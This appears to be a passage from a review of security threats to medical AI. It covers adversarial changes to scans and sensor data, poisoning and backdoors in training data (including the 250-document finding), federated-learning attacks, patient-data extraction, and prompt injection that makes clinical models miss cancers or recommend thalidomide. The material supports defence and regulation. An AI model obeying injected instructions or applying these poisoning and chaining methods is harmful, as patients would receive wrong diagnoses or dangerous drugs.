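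Of the pattern's successful attacks, 90.2% made the model report a heart attack by imitating a raised segment of the tracing that doctors also look for. Cardiologists judged changes of this size medically plausible, but Jia and Liao did not test how many cardiologists would make the wrong diagnosis.

In glucose management, the most dangerous false reading is a high one. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an attack that raises normal or low readings above 125 mg/dL when the patient is fasting, or 180 mg/dL after a meal. The model then predicts high glucose, and the app recommends insulin that the patient does not need. The researchers attacked a published prediction model because they could not obtain the confidential algorithm of the product they had in mind. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) simulates the same attack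 on a system in which the patient must approve each dose, but approval gives little protection if the patient sees the same false reading.

An attacker may be able to manipulate the data a model reads without tampering with the sensor. *GlucOS* (2024), which presents a security design for automated insulin delivery, assumes that sensors and pumps can be trusted. The paper notes that someone could still manipulate the system by serving the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, for example at a restaurant. The sensor would then accurately report glucose levels that the attacker had deliberately caused.

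### Would an attacker choose these methods?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that anyone who can alter a scan could also delete it, swap it for another patient's or lock the hospital out of its archive. All of these are simpler than calculating an adversarial example, and attackers have repeatedly made money from lockouts.

The objection is convincing when the change is invisible and a clinician also reads the scan. If a hidden pattern makes the AI miss a tumour, the radiologist can still see the tumour. Jia and Liao make a similar criticism of earlier attacks on heart tracings, arguing that cardiologists would dismiss the added noise as a technical fault. An attacker with this much access would achieve more by forging a finding that deceives both the clinician and the model.

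The argument that attackers have easier methods is much less convincing for fraud, where the attacker may be the person who took the picture. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if an AI system confirms the need for it. Ransomware would be useless to a dishonest dermatologist. Submitting another patient's melanoma would be risky, because medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could compare them with earlier ones. A faint change to the patient's own photograph would avoid that check, and if the case is borderline, a human reviewer might not object to the result. As evidence that the motive is real, they cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

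Attackers may also alter data instead of destroying it to avoid detection, since staff would notice a missing scan and retake it. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that criminals could extort a hospital by altering a few scans, telling the hospital what they had done and demanding payment to reveal which scans were false.

Large-scale attacks are also possible, because one pattern can work on many images and models, but they are harder to hide. The pattern that Wang and colleagues designed scatters a model's errors across many wrong answers. A laboratory would soon notice if its software suddenly performed no better than guessing, so such a pattern is better suited to sabotage than to a secret attack on one patient.

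The objection also assumes that the attacker has a choice. Someone who breaks into a sensor's Bluetooth link may only be able to change its readings. *ROAST* (2026), a study of attacks on patient monitoring, points out that safety interlocks may stop an intruder from commanding an insulin pump directly, but false glucose readings can still lead the system to recommend an unnecessary dose. Such weaknesses are common. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected hospital devices have known critical vulnerabilities. The case for taking input attacks seriously is therefore strongest for home devices that use other companies' sensors, and weakest for invisible changes to scans that a radiologist will read anyway.

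### Defences and their costs

The most dependable defence is to authenticate the data at its source. A scanner can digitally sign each image at capture, and viewing software can reject any image that no longer matches its signature. An attacker who knows how this works still cannot forge a signature without the secret key. The standard file format for medical images already supports signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them. In 2026 RSNA was still recommending them. Part of the cost is replacing old equipment, since some archives could not even support encryption.

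Signatures cannot help if the deception happens before capture, as with the patch on the lens or the calculated meal. They also don't protect against a dishonest clinic that controls the camera and its key. An alternative is a watermark, a hidden signal in the image that tampering disrupts. But watermarks add noise, which may interfere with diagnosis, and *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* treats the watermark itself as an attack on the model.

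Plausibility checks, which reject readings that the body could not produce, are easy to run but weak against an attacker who knows their limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app rejects any glucose reading that has changed by more than 3 mg/dL per minute. An attacker who adds 2 mg/dL per minute to a steady reading passes every check and raises the reading by 120 mg/dL in an hour. A stricter limit would reject some real rises after meals. Comparing several measurements helps, but *ROAST* describes an attacker who reads the patient's other data from the phone and keeps a false heart rate consistent with blood pressure.

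*ROAST* and *Learning from the Good Ones* both use a detector, a second model that learns what normal data looks like and blocks anything unusual before it reaches the main model. The attacker in *ROAST* does not know that the detector exists and tries only to mislead the main model. An attacker who did know could search for readings that mislead the main model and that the detector classifies as normal, so success against the uninformed attacker is weak evidence that the detector would stop an informed one. Finlayson and colleagues cite an earlier warning from computer vision, where researchers quickly broke several promising defences that obscured the information attackers use to calculate changes to the data.

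False alarms limit a detector's usefulness even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, a detector that was right 75% of the time on both real and fake images, like the average radiologist in the RSNA study, would wrongly flag about 2,500 real images in every 10,000 it checked, and staff would soon ignore it.

Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to mislead. Blurring or compressing each image before analysis is simple, but it did little in experiments by Pal and colleagues. Their attack lowered one classifier's score from 0.80 to 0.44, and blurring and compression each raised it to only about 0.46. In adversarial training, developers add altered images with the correct labels to the training data. When such images made up 75% of the adversarial training mix, the score under attack rose to 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

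Adversarial training does not depend on secrecy, but it may protect only against the kinds of change that developers include in the training. Jia and Liao found that training a heart model on faint noise also gave it 90.2% robustness against their smooth pattern, but training it only on the smooth pattern left it with 3% robustness against faint noise. An attacker who knew that a model had been trained only on the smooth pattern could use faint noise instead.

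Training a model to resist these attacks can make it much less accurate. When Jia and Liao trained a model on both kinds of change, its accuracy on unaltered recordings was only 71.2%. In *CPR* (2025), they add that adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, and that randomised smoothing, which can guarantee some robustness, is too slow for real-time monitoring. Finlayson and colleagues regard the loss of accuracy as an ethical problem. A defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points gives 20 more patients in every 1,000 a wrong result, even if nobody attacks the system.

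## Attacks on training data and software components

An attacker can also corrupt a clinical model before it reaches a hospital by tampering with the data, models or software that developers use to build it. Altering a scan or a glucose reading harms only the patients whose data the attacker can reach, but a corrupted model can harm patients at every hospital that installs it. The attacker may not need access to any of those hospitals.

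### From data collection to release

To train a model to detect lung cancer on chest X-rays, for example, developers need images that hospitals collect and radiologists label as showing cancer or not. Developers usually download a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a large collection of images, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled X-rays. Their code relies on software libraries that other people maintain. They save the trained model's parameters in a file that they release to hospitals.

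| Step | What an attacker could change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Adds false records or alters archived images | Staff who compare training copies with the originals |
| Labelling | Marks selected cancers as healthy | A second radiologist who reads the same images |
| Pretrained model | Publishes a model that fails in cases the attacker chose | The publisher or an outside researcher, but rarely the developer who downloads it |
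| Fine-tuning | Slips bad examples into a small dataset | The developer's data team |
| Software libraries | Hides malicious code in an update | The library's maintainers, or a company that scans code |
| Release | Replaces or edits the model file | The hospital, if it checks the file's signature |

Many people have access to the early steps of producing training data through their ordinary work. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. They note that hospitals check data for labelling mistakes and technical failures, not deliberate manipulation. An attacker might not need an insider. In one of their scenarios, several hundred recruits attend real appointments and describe scripted symptoms. Note-writing software accurately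 records what they say, and the hospital later uses the notes for training. The researchers have little confidence in this scenario, which has no precedent.

One attack on a pretrained model can affect many products. *BAPLe++* (2026) examines a variant that leaves the pretrained model intact. Developers can adapt a medical foundation model to a task by adding a prompt, here meaning a small set of learned values. An attacker could publish a corrupted prompt in a public repository, or run a service that trains prompts for customers. A hospital that sent its data to such a service could check that data carefully and find nothing wrong.

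Malicious code in a library can do whatever the clinical software has permission to do, such as skip a safety check or copy patient records. Some model file formats can also run code when someone opens them, so downloading a model can be as risky as installing a program. An attacker can also tamper with a model at the release step without changing its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts by editing a model's parameters directly.

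### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In the crudest form of data poisoning, the attacker mislabels many training images, which makes the model less accurate for everyone. Developers will probably catch this because they measure accuracy on examples they keep out of training (a validation set).

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray. The model learns to link the mark with a wrong answer while learning its normal task. The invented numbers below compare three versions of the lung cancer model.

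| Images | Clean model | Model with lower general accuracy | Model with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 validation images without the trigger | 9,500 correct | 9,000 correct | 9,500 correct |
| 100 cancers with the trigger | 95 correct | 90 correct | 0 correct |

A developer who has only the validation images can't tell the clean model from the one with the backdoor. If q is the share of validation images that contain the trigger, a is the accuracy on images without it and b is the accuracy on images with it, then

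measured accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × b

If no validation image contains the trigger (q = 0), the backdoor has no effect on measured accuracy, however badly the model fails on triggered images. This is true even for a validation set of a million images. If five of the 10,000 images contained the trigger by chance, the backdoor would lower accuracy only from 95% to 94.95%. Accuracy normally varies by about 0.2 percentage points between samples of this size, so nobody would notice the drop.

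The drawback of this secrecy for the attacker is that someone has to put the mark on a patient's image while the model is in use, which takes the same kind of access as altering the scan in other ways. A trigger that occurs naturally doesn't have to be added. Abtahi and colleagues warn of triggers that coincide with features of a demographic group, so that the missed cancers look like a familiar inequality in care instead of sabotage. But the validation set may then contain the trigger, and a developer who measures accuracy separately for each group could find it.

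### False medical facts in language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so an attacker can reach their training data by publishing something online. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Oermann and colleagues measured how medical misinformation would affect these models.

The researchers worked with The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, used an older chatbot model to write convincing falsehoods about them, and replaced some of the genuine text with these falsehoods. Models trained on the altered text repeated the falsehoods and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

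They then looked for the smallest share of false text that still did damage. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or fragments of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The false text came from 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at this level over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. Poisoning did not cause all of those errors, because models trained on clean text also get medical facts wrong.

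NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, describes GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets of the attack. In the passage that TechSpot quotes, however, the researchers only estimate that an attack on LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100.

The corrupted models performed about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks in the study, even though they had no backdoor and ordinary questions were enough to produce the false claims. The benchmarks probably missed the problem because medical benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions with fixed answers, and a model can choose the right option in an exam but still write harmful advice in its own words. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites this study in arguing that benchmark results cannot be the main evidence of safety. Further training and more careful instructions to the model did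 not remove the damage.

The researchers proposed a filter that checks the model's output by comparing its claims about medical terms with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The filter works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that figure does not account for false alarms. A database of general facts would also be little help with errors about one patient, such as recommending a standard antibiotic to someone who is allergic to it.

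### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. Under that assumption, poisoning larger models would take more documents because they learn from more text. The team trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

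The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The team found a similar pattern when fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

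This casts some doubt on the estimate for LLaMA 2, which assumes that 20 times as much training text requires 20 times as many false articles. The real number could be lower. But results for backdoors may not apply to general misinformation, because a false claim about vaccines has to compete with many true documents about vaccines, while an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data.

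The experiments also fall well short of showing that an attack could injure a patient, since a clinician would notice gibberish at once. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and a more selective one, such as recommending too much insulin for certain patients, might take more examples to teach. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the further training developers do before release. In one experiment, extra training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

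Abtahi and colleagues apply these findings to medicine. From 41 security studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise health care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Most of that evidence comes from simulations and laboratory benchmarks, including collections of everyday photographs. The paper opens with a hypothetical hospital network whose model misses early lung cancers in some demographic groups for years because an insider added 250 images to a million training images. Based on expert judgement, the authors estimate that such attacks commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months. They make a good case that hospitals are exposed, but they do not show that anyone has poisoned a clinical product.

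Attackers may also have quicker options than poisoning training data. *Embracing Large Language Models* argues that when a tool looks up documents while answering, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often the more pressing danger.

### Hospitals that train a model together

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient records, so some use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changed parameters, known as an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the result back for another round. Because the records never leave the hospital, nobody elsewhere can check them.

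In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a federated model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Radiotherapy teams can use synthetic CTs to calculate radiation doses without exposing the patient to a real CT. Four hospitals trained the model and a fifth only tested it, using data from 102 patients in all. The researchers mixed random noise into one hospital's training images and measured the synthetic scans' average error in Hounsfield units, the CT scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

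The table gives the error at the fifth hospital when the poisoned images came from the largest contributor. It also includes a defence in which the server takes the median (the middle value) of the hospitals' updates for each parameter instead of the average.

| Noise in one hospital's images | Error with averaging | Error with the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107.1 | 108.6 |
| 10% | 120.5 | 108.5 |
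| 50% | 207.0 | 113.6 |
| 100% | 787.0 | 130.6 |

The median works because one extreme value barely moves it. If four hospitals send the values 1, 2, 3 and 100 for some parameter, the average is 26.5 but the median is 2.5. Even with the median, pure noise from the largest hospital left the error at one of the other training hospitals about 30 units above normal.

Mild poisoning is harder to deal with. At 10% noise the median was sometimes no better than the average, probably because the poisoned hospital's update looked like one from a hospital with a different scanner. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that natural differences between sites make malicious participants harder to detect. Mild noise did less damage, but Raggio and colleagues worry that small, systematic errors could pass into dose calculations, because routine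 checks mainly confirm that the anatomy looks plausible. An attacker who designed the errors to shift the dose, instead of adding random noise, might do more harm with an update that is just as hard to detect.

### Extracting patient data and copying models

A trained model can leak information about the patients whose records were used to train it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record works out whether the developers trained the model on it. If they trained it only on records from people with cancer, learning that the patient's record was included reveals the diagnosis.

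Knolle and colleagues tested these attacks on models built from seven medical datasets, including images, heart tracings and health records. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, explains that earlier assessments measured only the average risk across patients. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but identified some patients with almost complete certainty. An average can hide this risk. For example, an attack that is always right about 1% of patients and no better than a coin toss for the rest would be right 50.5% of the time overall, which looks harmless. Patients from groups with little data were especially exposed, as were those whose data trained larger models.

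Federated learning does not prevent such attacks. Raggio and colleagues showed that the central server could tell whether a hospital had trained on a scan the server already had, with AUROC scores of 0.92 to 0.99. When the researchers tried to reconstruct scans from the model updates alone, they recovered only coarse outlines. Text may be more vulnerable, since *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in health care, warns that attackers could reconstruct intensive care notes and pathology reports from updates.

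Secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the sum of all the updates to the server, cut the AUROC scores to between 0.23 and 0.56, which Raggio and colleagues describe as close to guessing. However, an attacker could score 0.77 at the hospital with the 0.23 score by reversing every answer. That hospital had only 15 patients, so the result may be due to chance. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to stop, because the server cannot calculate the median of the updates from their sum. The researchers tested the two defences separately, and combining them would require more complex cryptography.

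Another defence is differential privacy, which adds measured noise during training so that no single patient has much influence on the model. TUM quotes one of the researchers as saying this does not affect the model's calculations. Raggio and colleagues are more cautious, because radiotherapy doses depend on precise values that noise could distort. Few hospitals have adopted such tools, according to Physics World (2026).

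An attacker can also copy the model itself, either by stealing the file or by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on its answers. Such a breach of confidentiality is a safety problem as well as a commercial one when the stolen information helps someone change a patient's care. In the attacks on chest X-rays by Finlayson and colleagues, faint changes to the images did more damage when the attacker had the classifier itself instead of a similar model. Any safety claim that relies on attackers not having the model fails once the model leaks. A stolen signing key is even worse, because the attacker can use it to make false sensor readings look genuine.

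A leaked list of training patients can affect care indirectly, even though it does not alter anyone's diagnosis. Knolle told Physics World that he fears patients will become less willing to share their data. Models would then have even less data from the minority groups for which they already tend to be less accurate.

### What the defences can and cannot establish

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. It makes anonymous tampering harder, and if a contributor turns out to be malicious, developers can remove that person's examples and retrain the model. It is much weaker against a trusted insider, whose false labels would come with an accurate record of who entered them. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy law can prevent investigators from comparing records across patients and hospitals, which might reveal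 a coordinated campaign.

Signed model files protect the last step in the same way that signatures protect scans, because the hospital's software refuses any file edited since the developer signed it. But a signature proves only who approved the file, not that its contents are sound. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software before the company signed it, so customers received a harmful update with a valid signature. Developers also have to sign every part that affects the output. In the attack that *BAPLe++* describes, a hospital could verify the foundation model's file and still load a corrupted prompt alongside it.

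A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, usually with their suppliers and versions. US law requires one for many connected medical devices. It is most useful when someone finds a flaw in a common component, such as a library for reading medical images. A hospital with good inventories can then quickly find out which of its products contain the vulnerable version, while a hospital without them has to ask each manufacturer.

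The software list contains little information about training data because developers use the data to set the model's parameters, then ship the parameters without the data. If two companies trained the same type of model with the same software, one on sound data and the other on poisoned data, their lists would be identical. Some newer inventory formats have entries for datasets and pretrained models. These would help a manufacturer identify affected products after someone reports a bad dataset, but the manufacturer could not tell from a dataset's name and version that 250 of its million images are false.

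Trigger searches look for the backdoor itself. For images, a typical search looks for one small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same wrong answer. But clean models have such weaknesses too. The single pattern that Wang and colleagues added to tissue images ruined the accuracy of unpoisoned models, so finding a harmful pattern does not prove that someone planted it.

Text allows far too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million phrases a second. Testing a phrase that resembles the trigger doesn't help much either, because the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned usually behaved normally when they were given such phrases. More efficient searches exist, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

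Abtahi and colleagues suggest looking for backdoors while the models are in use instead. A hospital would run several models on each case, such as products from different companies or earlier versions of the same one, and ask a clinician to review any case on which they disagree. The hospital doesn't need to know the trigger, because the disagreement appears when an attacker uses it. The researchers have not tested the idea in a hospital or worked out what it would cost. It depends on the models having different origins, because two products built on the same corrupted pretrained model could make the same mistake and so show no disagreement.

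## Attacks on clinical language models through text and images

An attacker can mislead a language model by writing an instruction into a document the model will read, without poisoning its training data or editing its parameters. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the model treats text or image content from an untrusted source as an instruction. Hospitals use language models to summarise records, draft replies to patients and answer clinicians' questions, and people outside the hospital wrote much of what those models read.

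### Why a model obeys a document

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a records system can display the text of a referral letter without ever executing it. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the clinician's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens, and each word of its answer depends on the whole sequence. If the clinician asks for a summary and the letter contains an instruction for AI software to leave out the penicillin allergy, nothing in the calculation stops that instruction from affecting the summary.

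Developers mark where each part of the sequence begins and train models to give the developers' instructions priority over anything in a document. This helps, but models learn this priority from examples, so they can fail on wording the examples did not cover. The security firm AppSec Labs concludes that a model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content, and that the application around it has to enforce the boundary.

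Prompt injection takes less skill than calculating an adversarial example, because the attacker writes in ordinary language and needs no copy of the model. An attacker can put instructions in patients' messages and forms, in letters and scanned documents from other clinics, or, if the model searches the web, in pages that anyone can publish. Medical images often contain text too, such as the labels on an ultrasound. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals receive scans from outside radiologists on unprotected discs, and that an instruction can be hidden in invisible characters or in a file's metadata. A clinician who opened such a file might not notice the instruction.

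Exposure to prompt injection varies by product. Steinlin observes in *Prompt injection in healthcare AI* that some health care developers dismiss the threat because their product is not a public chatbot, while others build elaborate defences for uses where it barely applies. An outsider has little opportunity to attack a tool that summarises only laboratory results. A tool that summarises the whole record is more exposed than it looks, because staff paste patients' messages and outside letters into their notes.

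### Missed tumours and surgical bleeding

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether hidden instructions could make models overlook cancer. They asked four general-purpose models to describe 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the typed request, in the image, or in another image given to the model first.

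| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models. Even without an attack, the models missed too many cancers for any hospital to have relied on them for diagnosis, so the study is better evidence of a general weakness than of danger to patients at the time.

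Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran similar tests on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies, using eight tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the attack was in the typed request, and to 50% when false text stayed on screen throughout the clip. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell further, from 74% to 26% with the typed attack and 22% with the on-screen text. Text that appeared only briefly reduced both models' accuracy much less.

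False text could make the models miss visible bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. A caption denying bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% on ten clips where bleeding was visible. A caption claiming bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3% on ten clips without any. OpenAI's o4-mini did as badly when the researchers disguised the text as information from the surgical equipment as it did with conspicuous captions.

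A surgeon watching the same screen would still see the blood, so the danger is greater in tasks that staff might hand over entirely, such as counting sponges to make sure none is left inside the patient.

### Dangerous drug recommendations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise patients directly. They simulated 216 conversations, half of them with an attack, using three small commercial models in 12 clinical scenarios. Partway through each attacked conversation, software added hidden text to the patient's message. In the less dangerous scenarios, the text contained arguments tailored to the patient's situation. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines.

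The attacks produced an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave one every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations. When the simulated patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, the model still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

Five clinicians had rated how much harm each recommendation could do.

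| Rating | Examples | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure | 27 of 27 |
| High | Red ginseng for rectal bleeding, oxycodone (an opioid) for a cough | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy | 42 of 45 |

The paper gives the last two results the other way round, but its labels appear to be swapped, because it lists five extremely high-harm scenarios (45 conversations) and four high-harm ones (36 conversations).

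In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three leading models. Malicious code in the patient's browser added the hidden text to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times, while none of them did so without the attack. With so few attempts, even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%.

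Unlike an instruction hidden in a letter, the false text in this attack reached the model as part of the patient's own message, so even perfect separation of requests from documents would not have helped. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's question can often also rewrite the answer on the screen, regardless of the model's output.

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or 2025, including those in Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 paper. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model released in 2026 would fail. The improvement between the two Gemini versions suggests that rates can fall, but the October 2025 results show that a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily safe, so a hospital needs results for the version it uses.

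### What the system has permission to do

The clinicians' ratings reflect what a treatment could do to a patient, but not how likely the patient is to receive it. If a chatbot recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient, a doctor would still have to prescribe it and a pharmacist would have to dispense it. A patient could buy red ginseng, which the clinicians generally rated as less dangerous, the same day.

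That likelihood depends on what the software can do without human involvement. A drafting tool only produces text for someone to read, while an agent is a language model that can also take actions through other software, often several in a row, so the same hidden instruction can do very different damage in each.

| Permission | What a successful injection could do | What could still protect the patient |
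|---|---|---|
| Draft text for a clinician | Leave an allergy out of a summary | The clinician checks the original record |
| Send messages | Give a patient false advice, or send records to an outsider | The patient questions the advice, but nobody can recall leaked records |
| Change records | Delete the allergy for every later reader | Someone compares the record with an earlier copy |
| Place orders | Order a dangerous drug or cancel a test | A pharmacist or nurse questions the order |

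Let A be the set of actions that the surrounding software permits, and h(a) the harm that action a would cause. If an attacker can make the model request any action, the worst single outcome is

max h(a), over every action a in A

Better training may make the most harmful action less likely, but only removing it from A, the set of available actions, rules it out. A hospital can remove the action without knowing what the attacker will write.

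Actions can do more harm in combination than alone. Suppose an agent can update a child's weight and order drugs, and ordinary software rejects any dose too large for the recorded weight. An injection could make the agent change the weight from 20 kg to 40 kg and then order twice the correct dose, which would pass the check. Similarly, an agent that can read outside messages, access patient records and send email could be made to send those records to whoever wrote a message, but this attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three permissions.

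### What each defence guarantees

Training a model to ignore injected instructions lowers the attacker's success rate but does not prevent every attack, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Clusmann and colleagues tried instructing the models to behave ethically, which reduced successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and check the first answer did not protect those three either. The second copy read the same image, so the hidden text could mislead it too.

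Attackers can evade filters that search for suspicious wording by rephrasing the injected instruction. Filtering the model's answers is also difficult because, as Lee and colleagues note, manipulated recommendations are hard to distinguish from the model's normal advice. They argue that defenders should concentrate on blocking the injection. Refusing whole categories of input is more dependable but makes the product less useful. Clusmann and colleagues, for example, had to leave Gemini 1.5 out of their attacks because it would not analyse radiology images.

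Separating trusted from untrusted content can guarantee that injected instructions do not reach the system that acts, if ordinary software enforces the separation. For example, one model with no permissions could read a referral letter and fill in a form that accepts only fixed answers, such as "yes", "no" or "not stated" for a penicillin allergy. A second system, which never sees the letter, would act on the form. An instruction injected into the letter could still make the first model enter "no" for an allergic patient, but it could not pass a command to the second system unless the form also accepted free text.

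UpDoc may show how this works in a medical device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that the agency cleared UpDoc in December 2025 and describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". In such a design, a language model talks to the patient but fixed rules determine the medical decision. An injected instruction cannot rewrite those rules, though it might still corrupt the information the model passes to them.

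It is debatable whether this counts as an authorised generative AI device. Mesko counted none in September, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both may exclude products in which fixed rules choose the treatment.

Limits on an agent's permissions also need to cover repeated use. Suppose software lets an agent raise a patient's insulin dose by no more than 10% a week. One successful prompt injection would do limited damage, but eight in consecutive weeks would more than double the dose (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A cap on the total increase would prevent this.

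### Whether clinicians would catch the error

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions, but they did not test whether this works. Lee and colleagues' study had no human participants, so it does not show how many of the unsafe recommendations a clinician would have stopped.

Clinicians may not reliably notice manipulation when nobody has warned them. Most of the radiologists in the RSNA study at first reported nothing artificial about the fake X-rays. The study did not test false advice about a real scan, which a radiologist can check against the scan itself.

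A summary that omits an allergy is harder to catch because it can still read well, and the clinician has to check the record to find what is missing. Doing that for every patient would take up most of the time the tool was meant to save. Review is therefore likely to be weakest in the tasks where hospitals have most reason to use language models.

Clinician approval of an agent's actions is also weak if the model writes the description being approved, because an injected instruction can falsify the description as well as the order. Ordinary software should instead show the exact drug, dose and patient from the order itself. The clinician then sees what will happen, but may not read it carefully, especially when approving dozens of routine orders a day. Before counting approval as a safeguard, a hospital could insert harmless test errors and measure how many its staff stop.

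### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked the public 26 questions about how to regulate these products. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is an FDA discussion paper, not guidance, and proposes no change in policy. US law sets binding cybersecurity requirements for devices separately.

Under the paper's approach, manufacturers might have to test their products against prompt injection. According to Innolitics, the paper suggests ten areas for testing, one of which is whether a product stays within its intended role despite prompt injection, emotional manipulation or a long conversation that gradually leads it off course. A product that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail. Agents would have to recognise errors in the tools they use and stop for human approval before taking irreversible actions. The tests would cover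 the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, which matters for security because permissions and filters are outside the language model.

The FDA also asks whether agents need additional oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency does not propose separate rules for them, according to a summary by another law firm, Covington (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

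The proposed tests would carry more weight for riskier products. The FDA would rate a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Software that advises on adjusting long-acting insulin would rank high even if it only gave information. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two scales to likelihood and severity in ISO 14971, since less human oversight makes harm from an error more likely. But neither scale measures how much untrusted content a product reads. A tool that summarises laboratory results and one that summarises patients' emails could receive the same rating, although an attacker can reach the second far more easily.

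Lenz also criticises the paper for not discussing how manufacturers should decide what counts as a pass. This is especially difficult for prompt injection. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for accidental errors in a drafting tool, but an attacker could keep reusing any attack that worked.

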